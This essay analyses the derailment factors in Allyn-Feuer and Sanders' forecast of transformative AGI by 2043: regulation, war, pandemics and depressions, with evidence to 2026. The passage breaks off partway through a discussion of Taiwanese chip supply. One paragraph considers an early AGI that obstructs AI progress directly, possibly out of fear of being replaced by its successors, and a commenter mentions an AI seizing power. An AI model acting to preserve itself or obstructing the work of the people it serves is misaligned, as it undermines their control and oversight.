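# Regulation, war, pandemics and depressions in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' forecast of transformative AGI by 2043

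## The forecast and what it counts as derailment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do the full range of human mental work. There is no agreed threshold for AGI, so forecasts of when it will arrive depend heavily on the forecaster's definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, set a high bar, requiring AI that does nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, and put the chance of reaching it by 2043 at 0.4%. They calculated this by multiplying ten probabilities. Five concern the technology itself, and the other five concern whether something like a war or a law delays it for too long.

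Ari Allyn-Feuer has a doctorate in bioinformatics and was director of AI product at the drug company GSK when the paper came out. Ted Sanders, a physicist by training who previously advised semiconductor companies, works at OpenAI. The views in the paper are theirs alone.

### The contest and its bar

The paper was an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that funds work on AI risk and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) launched the contest on March 10, 2023, in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Under the rules, $225,000 would be divided among six essays that informed the thinking of a panel of Open Philanthropy staff, and one of the two questions was the probability that AGI would be developed by January 1, 2043 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). The panelists' own answers ranged from about 10%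 to about 45%, so even the lowest was about 25 times the paper's forecast of 0.4%. The paper did not win. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed six winners out of 135 submissions and added that another panel could reasonably have picked a different set, so the result is weak evidence about the forecast either way.

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" for about the cost of a human worker or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this literally and add two requirements. The definition does not mention deployment, but they infer from the contest's interest in existential risk that the systems must be in use at scale by the deadline. They also set a price of $25 an hour in today's money, which has to cover running the AI, any robot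 body the job needs, and a share of the training cost. That price is generous, since nine in ten of the world's workers earn less.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call AI that clears this bar "transformative AGI". The term excludes some astonishing advances, such as an AI as intelligent as a person that needs outsized computing resources, or robots that can do most manual labour but cost more than low human wages. Even if the world had both in 2042, the answer to the contest question, as they read it, would be no. An event could therefore derail transformative AGI without stopping AI research, by holding up the chip factories and power plants that cheap, widespread AGI would need.

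### Ten conditional probabilities

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another holds. The chance that the world builds enough chip factories for AGI is small if nobody has AGI software worth running. It is much larger if somebody does, because investors then have a reason to pay for the factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list events that must all happen, put them in order, and estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The chance that they all happen is then the product:

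P(all ten) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(10, given 1 to 9)

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this a cascade. The formula is a theorem of probability and does not require the events to be independent, so correlation between the steps does not invalidate the method. Only the estimates can be wrong. A forecaster should estimate each later step as if the earlier, unlikely ones had already happened, but may slip back into picturing today's world. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this danger and cite the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of the Republican nomination by multiplying six stages at 50% each. A candidate who has survived five such stages probably has a better than even chance at the sixth. The authors think they avoided this error. Critics disagree, and also accuse them of double counting by letting the same obstacle lower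 two or more factors.

These are the ten factors, with the running product for 2043 and a second set of estimates that the authors made for 2100:

| Factor | By 2043 | Running product | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% | not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.84% | 75% |
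| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.30% | 90% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.06% | 99% |
| No derailment from human regulation | 70% | 0.74% | 90% |
| No derailment from delay that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.67% | 95% |
| No derailment from war | 70% | 0.47% | 90% |
| No derailment from pandemics | 90% | 0.42% | 95% |
| No derailment from severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% | 98% |

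The first five rows are the technical stages, and their probabilities multiply to 1.06%. The last five are the derailment factors, whose probabilities multiply to 37.7%. Multiplying the two results gives the 0.4% forecast. Nearly all of the pessimism is therefore about technology, since the technical stages reduce the probability by a factor of about 94 and the derailment factors reduce it by a factor of less than 3.

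Setting a factor to 100% removes its effect on the forecast. Removing all five derailment factors gives 1.06%, just high enough to make the paper's title false, although the inputs are nowhere near that precise. Removing only war gives 0.57%, as does removing only regulation. Removing only pandemics gives 0.44%, and removing only depressions gives 0.42%. Removing all four but keeping AI-caused delay (the 10% risk that early AGIs slow things down, or advise people to) gives 0.95%. Removing all five and also setting the factors for algorithms and fast learning to 100% gives only 4.4%, still less than half the lowest judge's figure.

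The derailments hardly matter to a reader who accepts the forecast's technical numbers, but they matter much more to one who thinks those numbers are too low. A reader who thought the technical stages 50% likely and kept the forecast's derailment factors would end up at 19%, a loss of 31 percentage points. It is unclear whether such a reader is entitled to keep those factors, because they depend on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' view of when transformative AGI would arrive.

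### What a derailment factor measures

An event counts as a derailment only if it delays transformative AGI past the 2043 deadline. A war that happens and costs the field two years it could spare does not count. Behind a derailment factor there are thus two estimates, the chance of a severe event and the chance that such an event, if it comes, makes the world miss the deadline:

derailment factor = 1 − P(severe event) × P(missed deadline, given the event)

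Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of war at 40% and the chance that it would derail progress at about 75%. Together these give a 30% chance of derailment, and so a factor of 70%. For depressions they use 10% and 50%, which give a 5% chance of derailment and a factor of 95%. They are less explicit about pandemics. They give 95% for natural pandemics and 95% for engineered ones, which multiply to about 90%. Each 95% already allows for a pandemic that happens but does the schedule no lasting harm. Regulation gets a single guess, a 70% chance that humans will not stall the technology. They don't estimate separately how likely strict rules are or how many years of delay they would cause, so a sceptic can't dispute those parts individually, as they could with the war estimate.

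Each derailment factor in the table is the chance that the event does not delay AGI beyond 2043. For war, the table therefore implies a 30% chance of such a delay, not a 30% chance of war. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in an online discussion of the paper whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a war between China and Taiwan would make AGI impossible. Sanders said no, and explained that "our forecasts are not the odds of wars, pandemics, and depressions not occurring". He expected that most of these events would not delay AGI beyond 2043, so the forecast covered only the most severe ones and assumed that a good fraction of those would not cause a fatal delay either. The war estimate depends heavily on which wars count as severe, since the paper assumes that only one severe war in four would not delay AGI beyond 2043.

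The wars, pandemics and other derailments in the forecast would happen before transformative AGI is developed, though the order of the rows could also be misread as placing them afterwards. Once all five technical stages are complete, transformative AGI exists and can no longer be derailed. Sanders clarified this in the same discussion by reducing the cascade to two steps: the probability of developing transformative AGI if there are no derailments, and the probability of a derailment in a world otherwise on track. A world is on track if it would reach transformative AGI by 2043 without a derailment. The authors expect regulation, war and engineered pandemics to threaten progress more in a world approaching AGI than in the present one, and natural pandemics to threaten it less.

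### Why a short delay can be enough

How often a severe event makes the world miss the 2043 deadline depends on how much time there was to spare. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume there would be little. If transformative AGI comes by 2043, they think it more likely than not to come near the end of the period, "say, in the final five years". This assumption follows from their low technical probabilities. If only about one world in a hundred develops transformative AGI by 2043, those that do probably only just meet the deadline. A two-year delay would make a world due to finish in mid-2041 miss it, whereas a world due to finish in 2031 could be delayed by a decade and still be in time.

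Late arrival also leaves more years in which something can go wrong. To turn a yearly risk into a risk over a longer period, the authors rely on a standard formula. If an event has probability *p* in any one year, the chance of a year without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* such years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one event in *n* years is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A once-a-century event has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, so its chance over 20 years is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2%. With five independent kinds of such event, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The authors use these figures to argue that any 20-year forecast should account for rare disasters, which seems right. The 63% chance that at least one of these events happens is close to the 62% chance of derailment (100% minus 37.7%) only by coincidence.

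By the same formula, the later transformative AGI arrives, the greater the total risk of derailment beforehand. Counting from 2023, a 1% annual risk compounds to 16.5% over the 18 years to 2041, compared with 7.7% over the eight years to 2031. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also repeatedly use the formula in reverse to convert other people's forecasts from one period to another. For instance, a 10% risk over five years becomes 34% over twenty.

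All of this assumes that the risk is the same every year and that a year without a disaster doesn't change the risk in the next. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call the assumption of constant risk "doubtless wrong, but hopefully not too wrong" in their discussion of pandemics. It fits poorly with their belief that several of these dangers grow as AGI gets nearer, and for those dangers they adjust the result by judgement.

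Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that their derailment estimates depend heavily on the assumption that transformative AGI arrives late. They write that a reader who expects it within five or ten years may want to "substantially reduce our forecasts of derailment". The reader above who put the technical stages at 50% therefore cannot simply multiply by 37.7%, because if the technology is easier than the authors think, it probably comes sooner, leaving less time for a setback to occur and more time to recover from one.

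More recent forecasts suggest there may be more room for delay than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. In a survey from April and May 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039. If the probability between 2039 and 2050 is spread evenly, the years 2040 to 2042 add only about seven percentage points to the 25%, so in most scenarios where agreement comes before 2043, it comes at least three years early. However, the survey's AGI is easier to achieve, because it excludes physical work and may cost up to five times as much as human labour.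 Developing the robots and reaching the lower prices that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require could use up much of that time.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimates for 2100 show how much the derailment factors depend on the deadline. The probability of avoiding each of the five derailments rises to between 90% and 98%, and the probability of avoiding all five rises from 37.7% for 2043 to 72% for 2100. The combined probability of the technical stages rises from 1.06% to 57%, and the whole forecast rises from 0.4% to 41%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders present this as evidence that multiplying many factors does not force a low answer. They do not derive the 2100 figures in detail, but the reasoning behind the derailment factors is clear. A war, pandemic or depression could stop AGI development for decades and still leave time to finish before the end of the century. Only a lasting inability to build transformative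 AGI, or a lasting lack of interest in it, would count as derailment.

The change comes entirely from the second of the two estimates behind each factor, since disasters are more likely over a longer period. For example, the authors put the yearly risk of a depression at 0.5%. At that rate, the chance of at least one between 2023 and 2100 is about 32%, roughly three times the chance by 2043. Yet the chance of derailment by depression falls from 5% to 2%, so the share of depressions that make the world miss the deadline has to drop from one in two to about one in sixteen.

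## Regulation, pandemics and depressions: estimates from judgement and historical rates

### Regulation

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders support their 70% guess on regulation with a list of technologies that societies could have pursued but largely chose not to. The list includes biological weapons since about the 1940s, nuclear power since the 1970s, human cloning since the 1990s, consumer genetic tests in the United States from 2013 to 2017, and germline editing (changing human DNA in a way that children inherit) since about 2017.

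These cases show that governments can hold a technology back, but they don't show how often it happens, because the list contains only technologies that met resistance. A base rate would also have to include technologies that people feared but adopted anyway. Human cloning also differs from AI, because countries gave up little money or power by banning it. Nuclear power is a better comparison, since it had great economic value and still stalled in much of the West, although high building costs also contributed. The American regulator kept most of the genetic tests off the market for only about four years, but a delay that short could still push AGI past 2043 if it would otherwise arrive shortly before then.

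Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the pressure to regulate to grow as AGI gets closer. Once computers can think and talk, and get cheaper every year, people will fear for their jobs and governments will see a threat to national security. The public might also come to share the contest judges' worry about existential risk, or decide that it is wrong to create and delete AGIs at will. Rival countries could cut off parts of the supply chain, from neon gas to chip-making tools. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the economic benefits will most likely outweigh these pressures. Rivalry could also have the opposite effect to the one they describe, because a government that fears falling behind has a reason not to regulate its own companies.

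One commenter who rejected the war estimate did not necessarily disagree with the 70% estimate for regulation, but he would usually leave regulation out of such a forecast because he wanted to be able to tell people what will happen if nobody acts. This is a good reason to report the forecast both with and without regulation. The 0.4% is low partly because it allows for regulation, so a government could not safely use it as a reason not to regulate.

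The separate 90% chance of avoiding delay caused by AI itself is also a guess. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine an early AGI, superintelligent but too expensive to be transformative, that warns people to slow down or slows progress directly. It might foresee a catastrophe or fear being replaced by its successors. Another commenter asked why this wasn't just regulation, unless the AI had already seized power. He is right about the warnings, which delay nothing until people act on them. That leaves only cases where the AI obstructs the work directly, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give no reason to put those at 10%. Together, the factors for regulation and AI-caused delay imply a 37% chance that a deliberate slowdown pushes transformative AGI past the deadline, which is higher than the 30% for war. Dropping the AI-caused factor would raise the forecast from 0.40% to 0.44%.

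### What governments have done since 2023

Governments have started to regulate AI, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted, but so far they have mostly asked for disclosure. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Since August 2025 it has required companies to document their general-purpose models and to assess the most powerful ones for serious risks. The Act doesn't require companies to have a licence to train a model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

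California and New York both enacted laws in late 2025 that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Federal policy moved toward less regulation. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a Biden order that required developers to report their largest training runs, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

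Opposition became more direct in November 2026. On November 3, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to a CNBC count (*Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, Political Wire, 2026). On November 12, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026).

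Rules that have delayed frontier AI are much harder to find. Italy's privacy regulator kept ChatGPT out of the country for about a month in 2023, and Meta launched its AI assistant in the European Union only in March 2025, after a dispute with regulators over data. Both delays limited where people could use a product but didn't slow the improvement of the underlying models. A company that loses a local vote can usually build its data centre somewhere else, though this gets harder if enough places refuse. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit have requested the kind of halt that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind, but filing the suit did not itself halt development.

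Events since 2023 make strict rules look more plausible, but so far they give little reason to think such rules would cause a long delay. This is only weak evidence against the estimate, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the strongest reaction when AGI was visibly close.

### Natural pandemics

The 90% estimate for pandemics relies on more arithmetic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start with natural pandemics on the scale of the 1918 influenza, which they say killed about 1% of humanity. They put the risk of such a pandemic at 1% a year, or 18% over 20 years, and the chance of derailment at 5%. This implies that a little more than one in four such pandemics would delay transformative AGI beyond 2043. A severe pandemic could kill researchers, disrupt chip supply chains and deter investment in new fabs. In the other cases, the delay might be short, or vaccines might arrive quickly, perhaps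 with help from AI.

The 1% comes from Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They compiled a record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and fitted a curve to their intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They combined this curve with the number of epidemics observed between 2000 and 2019 to estimate the risk today. In the paper's original version, a pandemic as intense as that of 1918 would occur once every 400 years on average. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they thought could happen over the coming decades, the interval would fall to 127 years. That is 0.8% a year, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders seem to have rounded up to 1%.

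The journal corrected these numbers in *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, published in March 2023, three months before the forecast came out. The corrected intervals are more than twice as long. The 20-year chances below follow from the constant-risk formula.

| Estimate for a 1918-scale pandemic | Average interval | Chance in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
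| Original, at today's rate of new diseases | 400 years | 4.9% |
| Original, if the rate triples | 127 years | 14.6% |
| Used by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 100 years | 18.2% |
| Corrected, at today's rate | 879 years | 2.3% |
| Corrected, if the rate triples | 292 years | 6.6% |

Even the 6.6% assumes that the rate triples immediately and stays there for 20 years. If one in four of these pandemics would derail AGI, as the forecast implies, the chance of derailment is below 2% and the factor should be at least 98%. Keeping the 5% would require three in four to derail it. The true risk may be lower still, because Marani and colleagues left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so their curve describes diseases that modern medicine did little to control.

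Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also considered a lower forecast. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median member of Sanders' team of about 30 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave a 3% chance that a natural pandemic would kill at least 1% of humanity by 2050. They discount this forecast because they say it concerns something worse than 1918, but they also put the 1918 death toll at 1% of humanity. Over 20 years, the team's forecast converts to about 2%, very close to the corrected estimate at today's rate. If that is right, the 5% chance of derailment is more than double the chance of the pandemic.

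Milder pandemics could make up some of the difference, but COVID-19 killed millions of people without stopping AI progress. The paper gives a 2% annual risk of another pandemic like COVID-19, which implies a 33.2% chance of at least one within 20 years. It mistakenly lists that chance as 66.8%, which is the chance of having none. The mistake doesn't affect the final estimate.

### Engineered pandemics

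For pandemics that people cause, whether by accident or on purpose, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders convert three forecasts into a risk over roughly 20 years:

- A 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100. Spread evenly over 92 years, this is about 0.1% a year, or 2.3% by 2042.
- The median on Sanders' tournament team was a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic killing at least 1% of humanity by 2050, or about 2% by 2042.
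- The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at 3% over a century, or about 0.6% over 20 years. The authors suppose that a pandemic bad enough to derail AGI is ten times as likely as one that causes extinction, which gives 6%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjust their 2% to 6% range for pandemics in both directions. Some pandemics would come too late or do too little damage to matter, which might halve the range to between 1% and 3%. Better biotechnology and AI might double it to between 4% and 12%. They settle on 5% as a compromise, which equals the average of the midpoints of the two adjusted ranges.

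The three forecasts agree less than they appear to, because they describe disasters of very different sizes. A billion deaths is more than ten times 1% of humanity. The top of the range depends entirely on the guess that Ord's figure should be multiplied by ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also summarise the evidence as a roughly 3% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills about 1% of humanity. Their 5% chance of derailment is higher than that, so the estimate holds only if AI raises the risk considerably.

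Newer forecasts suggest that AI could make a human-caused epidemic more likely. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that an OpenAI model had already done it by April 2025. In another scenario, where AI gave many non-experts a dangerous skill, the experts thought safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

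*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a similar estimate for epidemics caused by a lone attacker, with the annual risk rising from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI spreads the relevant skills. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's later *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after a randomised trial found that AI helped people with laboratory tasks less than the forecasters had expected. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. That question covered harms of all kinds, so the answers can't be converted into an estimate of pandemic risk.

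Over 20 years, an annual risk of 0.3% compounds to 6% and one of 1.5% to 26%. Neither number can replace the 5%, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far too small to derail AGI. One that killed 1% of humanity would be about 800 times as deadly. On the curve that Marani and colleagues fitted to natural epidemics, only about one in 90 of those that kill 100,000 people in a year would be that severe. Engineered diseases may not follow the same curve, since someone who wanted to cause a catastrophe would try to make a disease that killed more people. The newer forecasts therefore support raising the estimate to account for AI, but they don't show whether 5% is too high or too low.

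Keeping 95% for engineered pandemics and using 98% for natural ones gives a combined factor of 93%. The forecast of transformative AGI by 2043 would rise from 0.40% to 0.41%.

### Depressions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the annual risk of a depression at 0.5% because they count the Great Depression as the only slump in about 200 years of American history that slowed technology. They assume that half of such depressions would derail AGI.

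If depressions strike at random, one in 200 years is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8% a year, or from less than 1% to more than 40% over 20 years. In *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, Barro and Ursúa (2008) looked across dozens of countries for falls of at least 10% in output or consumption per person. They found that such a crisis began in a given country in about 3.6% of years, seven times the rate that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use. But many of those crises came with the world wars, and most hit countries that matter little to AI development. The forecast's lower rate is reasonable, because a slump would have to hit the United States or most of the world economy to threaten AGI.

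The share of depressions that would derail AGI is more doubtful. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that American patent applications fell by more than 40% during the Depression and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s. They also suggest that the mild recession of 1969 may have squeezed the budget for missions after Apollo and so set back interplanetary travel by decades. The patent figures exaggerate the effect of the Depression, since the long recovery includes the Second World War. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that people kept inventing things throughout the 1930s.

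Economic historians have found more progress in that decade than the patent count would suggest. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, argued that American productivity grew unusually fast between 1929 and 1941 because of advances in technology and organisation. Nanda and Nicholas (2014), in *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation during the Great Depression?*, found that bank failures did reduce innovation at nearby firms, especially in capital-intensive industries. The national effect was smaller because many research-intensive firms were in places with healthier banks or needed less capital.

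A commenter on the forecast thought perhaps one financial crisis in ten would substantially derail AGI in a world on track for it. With a 10% chance of a crisis, the chance of derailment is 1%, which gives a factor of 99%. He saw no sign that past crises had slowed scientific publishing, patenting or the growth of AI models, and he expected investors to protect the technology closest to AGI even if they cut everything else. He also thought a depression would be less likely than it has been historically in a world where AI was already doing much of the work. He conceded that a fall in capital spending might start to matter once the best models became extremely expensive.

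By 2026, Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic also made an operating loss and had raised money through convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. It can meet its commitments only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying money, and a depression would threaten both. AI now looks more like the capital-intensive industries that suffered in the 1930s than like the software business the commenter had as evidence.

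This makes one in ten look too low, but it doesn't show that one in two is right. Governments or richer companies could take over unfinished data centres, and a slump early in the period would leave time to recover. AI investment could also collapse without a depression if investors stopped expecting good returns, and a base rate for depressions wouldn't include that. Using 99% instead of 95% would raise the overall forecast only from 0.40% to 0.42%.

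## War: an estimate built from other people's forecasts

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate a 40% chance of a severe war by the end of 2042, and a roughly 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline. Multiplied together, these give a 30% chance of derailment by war, which leaves the 70% factor in their forecast. They say they aren't experts in forecasting war, so they based the 40% largely on forecasts that other people made between 2021 and 2023. The 75% is their own judgement.

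Most of the forecasts came from superforecasters, from polls of international relations scholars, and from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict world events without betting money. Others came from betting markets and from Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with a strong record. These are the most important ones:

| Event | Forecaster and date | Probability | Happened by December 2026? |
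|---|---|---|---|
| China–Taiwan conflict with over 100 deaths within five years | Six superforecasters, July 2021 | 14% | No |
| China uses force against Taiwan within a year | Poll of scholars, March 2022 | 7% answered yes | No |
| China invades Taiwan by 2025, 2030 or 2035 | Metaculus, May 2023 | 5%, 29%, 40% | No |
| China blockades Taiwan by 2025, 2030 or 2035 | Metaculus, May 2023 | 11%, 35%, 45% | No |
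| China–Taiwan conflict with over 100 deaths by 2026 | Metaculus, May 2023 | 23% | No |
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year | Samotsvety, October 2022 | 16% | No |
| War between great powers by 2043 | Metaculus, October 2022 | 45% | No |
| Third world war by 2050 | Metaculus, May 2023 | 23% | No |
| Nuclear war kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050 | Sanders' tournament team, October 2022 | 2% | No |

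### How the forecasts became 40%

Few of these forecasts extend to 2043, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extrapolated the shorter ones by assuming a constant annual risk. The six superforecasters gave an 86% chance of avoiding a deadly conflict for five years. At that rate, the chance of avoiding one for fifteen years is 0.86^3, or 64%, which leaves a 36% chance of conflict.

In polls taken in three successive years, 6%, 11% and 7% of the scholars predicted that China would use force against Taiwan in the coming year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders averaged these figures to about 8%, treated that as a yearly probability, and calculated a 71% chance that China would use force within fifteen years. They used the Metaculus forecast of a 40% chance of invasion by 2035 without extending it, and it lies near the bottom of the range.

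For global war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders trusted the tournament team's 2% more than the 20% to 45% on Metaculus, where forecasters have no money at stake. But they considered 2% a lower bound, because a nuclear war could delay AGI without killing a tenth of humanity. They estimated a 10% chance of nuclear war between great powers and a 70% chance that such a war would derail AGI, which gives a combined chance of 7%.

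Allyn-Feuer and Sanders then favored the low end of both sets of forecasts, perhaps 30% for Taiwan and 10% for global war, because they had lived roughly 35 years without a war between great powers. They raised the total to 40% because they expect progress towards AGI to make war more likely. A government that saw a rival about to automate its whole economy might fear for its own exports and security and decide it had little time to act. AI could also upset the military balance.

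Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe this last adjustment as substantial, but its size depends on how much the risks of a war over Taiwan and a global war overlap. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 37%, and the danger from AGI adds only three percentage points. If every global war began over Taiwan, the combined chance would be 30%, and the danger from AGI would add ten points. Considerable overlap seems likely, since the six superforecasters also gave a 75% chance that the United States would try to sink Chinese ships if China invaded.

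### What polls, markets and constant risk can show

The 71% deserves very little weight. A poll that asks for a yes or no answer measures how many people think an event more likely than not, not how likely they think it is. If every scholar put the risk at 8%, all of them would answer no and the method would give a risk of zero. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders trusted these polls because the scholars had correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine by a margin of three to one in January 2022. But that was one correct prediction, made when Russian troops had already massed at the border.

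The superforecasters' 14% is a real probability, but it covers any conflict with more than 100 deaths. A naval battle could kill that many people without interrupting any chip factory. On the other hand, a fifteen-year period starting in July 2021 ends in 2036, seven years before the 2043 deadline. At the same rate, the risk over twenty years would be 45%.

Assuming a constant risk also ignores uncertainty about the rate. Suppose it is equally likely that China has no intention of attacking, making the yearly risk zero, or that the yearly risk is 6%. The average is 3%, about the same as the superforecasters' rate, but the chance of war over fifteen years is 30%, rather than the 37% implied by a constant 3% risk. Each year without war would also make it more likely that China has no intention of attacking.

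History gives a rough check on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' 30% estimate. They count 44 years of unofficial ceasefire between China and Taiwan, from 1979 to 2023. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the risk of something that has not yet happened, starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After 44 years without war, it gives a 45/65 chance of 20 more, which leaves a 31% chance of war. The agreement is reassuring, though the rule takes no account of China's military build-up or its leaders' statements.

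Betting markets have the advantage that mistakes cost money, but they price small or distant risks poorly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that when a contract costs five cents on the dollar, other traders must spend $19 to offset every $1 a manipulator spends pushing the price up. A trader who bets on a distant event also gives up years of interest, and the winner of a bet on nuclear war may not be able to collect.

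Extending such prices over many years makes the problem worse. In mid-April, Miller (2026) reported in *Taiwan Invasion Market Holds Steady Following KMT Leader's China Visit* that traders gave a 3% chance of a Chinese invasion by June 30, which did not happen. At a constant rate, that would be about 14% a year and 91% over sixteen years, far above any of the long-range forecasts.

Markets may be more useful for spotting an imminent attack than for forecasting a war in 2040, because nobody has inside information about a war that far away. According to Francis (2026), in *Prediction Market Odds*, large bets on unlikely military events on the betting site Polymarket win 52% of the time, which may mean that some bettors have seen classified information.

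### Taiwan forecasts up to December 2026

Every question in the table that has closed resolved as no war. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too high. If the four Taiwan forecasts that have come due (14%, 5%, 11% and 23%) had been exactly right and the questions independent, there would still have been a 56% chance that all four resolved as no. Because the questions overlap, the chance would have been higher.

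Forecasters didn't become much more optimistic about Taiwan as the years passed without an invasion. In July 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) gave a 30% chance by 2030 and 41% by 2035, almost the same as in May 2023. If they had assumed a constant yearly risk, their 2030 forecast would have fallen to about 21%, since there was less time left. They must have come to think that each remaining year was more dangerous. Their forecasts also vary a good deal, and in February 2025 they were 25% and 35%.

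In April 2026, traders in Manifold's market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* put the chance at 35%. This estimate adds little independent support, because Manifold uses play money and settles the market according to the answer on Metaculus.

US intelligence agencies have become less worried about an invasion of Taiwan in the next year or two. In their annual threat assessment of March 18, 2026, they concluded that China's leadership had no current plan to invade in 2027 and had set no date for unification (Army Times, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). They also believed that Chinese officials saw a high risk that an amphibious invasion would fail (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026).

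By October, US officials thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 increasingly unlikely, people familiar with their thinking told Reuters (*US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, The Straits Times, 2026). One reason was an anti-corruption campaign that had set back the Chinese military and left only two active members, including President Xi Jinping, on a commission that used to have seven. Another was that Beijing wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government. The officials expected the danger to grow if the governing party won again.

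The purge is hard to interpret. The Estonian defence institute ICDS (2026) thought an attack unlikely while two men ran the commission, but it also raised the possibility that Xi had removed his top general, Zhang Youxia, for resisting an early attack. Zhang had reportedly preferred to be ready by 2035, still before the 2043 AGI deadline.

These assessments make little difference to a forecast that runs to 2043. If there is no war before 2028, the superforecasters' original rate again gives a 36% chance of war in the remaining fifteen years. Laplace's rule, applied to the 47 quiet years up to 2026, gives 25% for the next sixteen years. The authors' estimate of 30% still lies between the two.

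A blockade may be a more important risk than an invasion. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, noted that the public part of the US assessment covers only an invasion, although China has other military options. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Chinese invasion of Taiwan* page gave a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade by 2030 and 70% by 2035, up from 35% and 45% in May 2023. Only 90 people contributed to the newer forecast. A blockade could end within weeks, but Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a long one could shut down its chip factories.

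### How a conflict over Taiwan would cut the supply of chips

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider an invasion of Taiwan the likeliest way for AGI to miss the deadline because of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the most advanced chips for firms such as Nvidia and Apple. They argue that even a quick and bloodless invasion, which other countries answered only with sanctions, would drastically reduce chip production. It could do so in several ways:

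- **Sabotage:** Taiwan's government, TSMC's employees or the United States might wreck the fabs to keep them out of Chinese hands. Fighting could also destroy them by accident.
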